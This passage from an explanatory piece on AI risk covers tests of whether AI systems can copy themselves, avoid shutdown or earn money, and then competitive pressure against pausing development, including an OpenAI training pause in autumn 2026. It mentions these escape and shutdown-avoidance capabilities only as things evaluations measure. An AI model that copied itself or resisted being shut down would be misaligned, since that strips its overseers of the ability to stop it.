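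They also disagree about whether the first serious failure would be survivable. Tests of whether AI can copy itself to other computers, avoid being shut down or earn its own money can show how close it is to causing a failure that isn't. If an AI can do none of these things, its developers have room to make mistakes. Once a model can do them, the tests are less helpful because they don't show whether people could still stop it.

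The answer to Christiano's question about cost depends on how companies behave as well as on engineering. Even if safe development takes only twice as long, a company that fears its competitors may not wait. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026, and Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but no leading AI company has yet shown that it would stop for a year.
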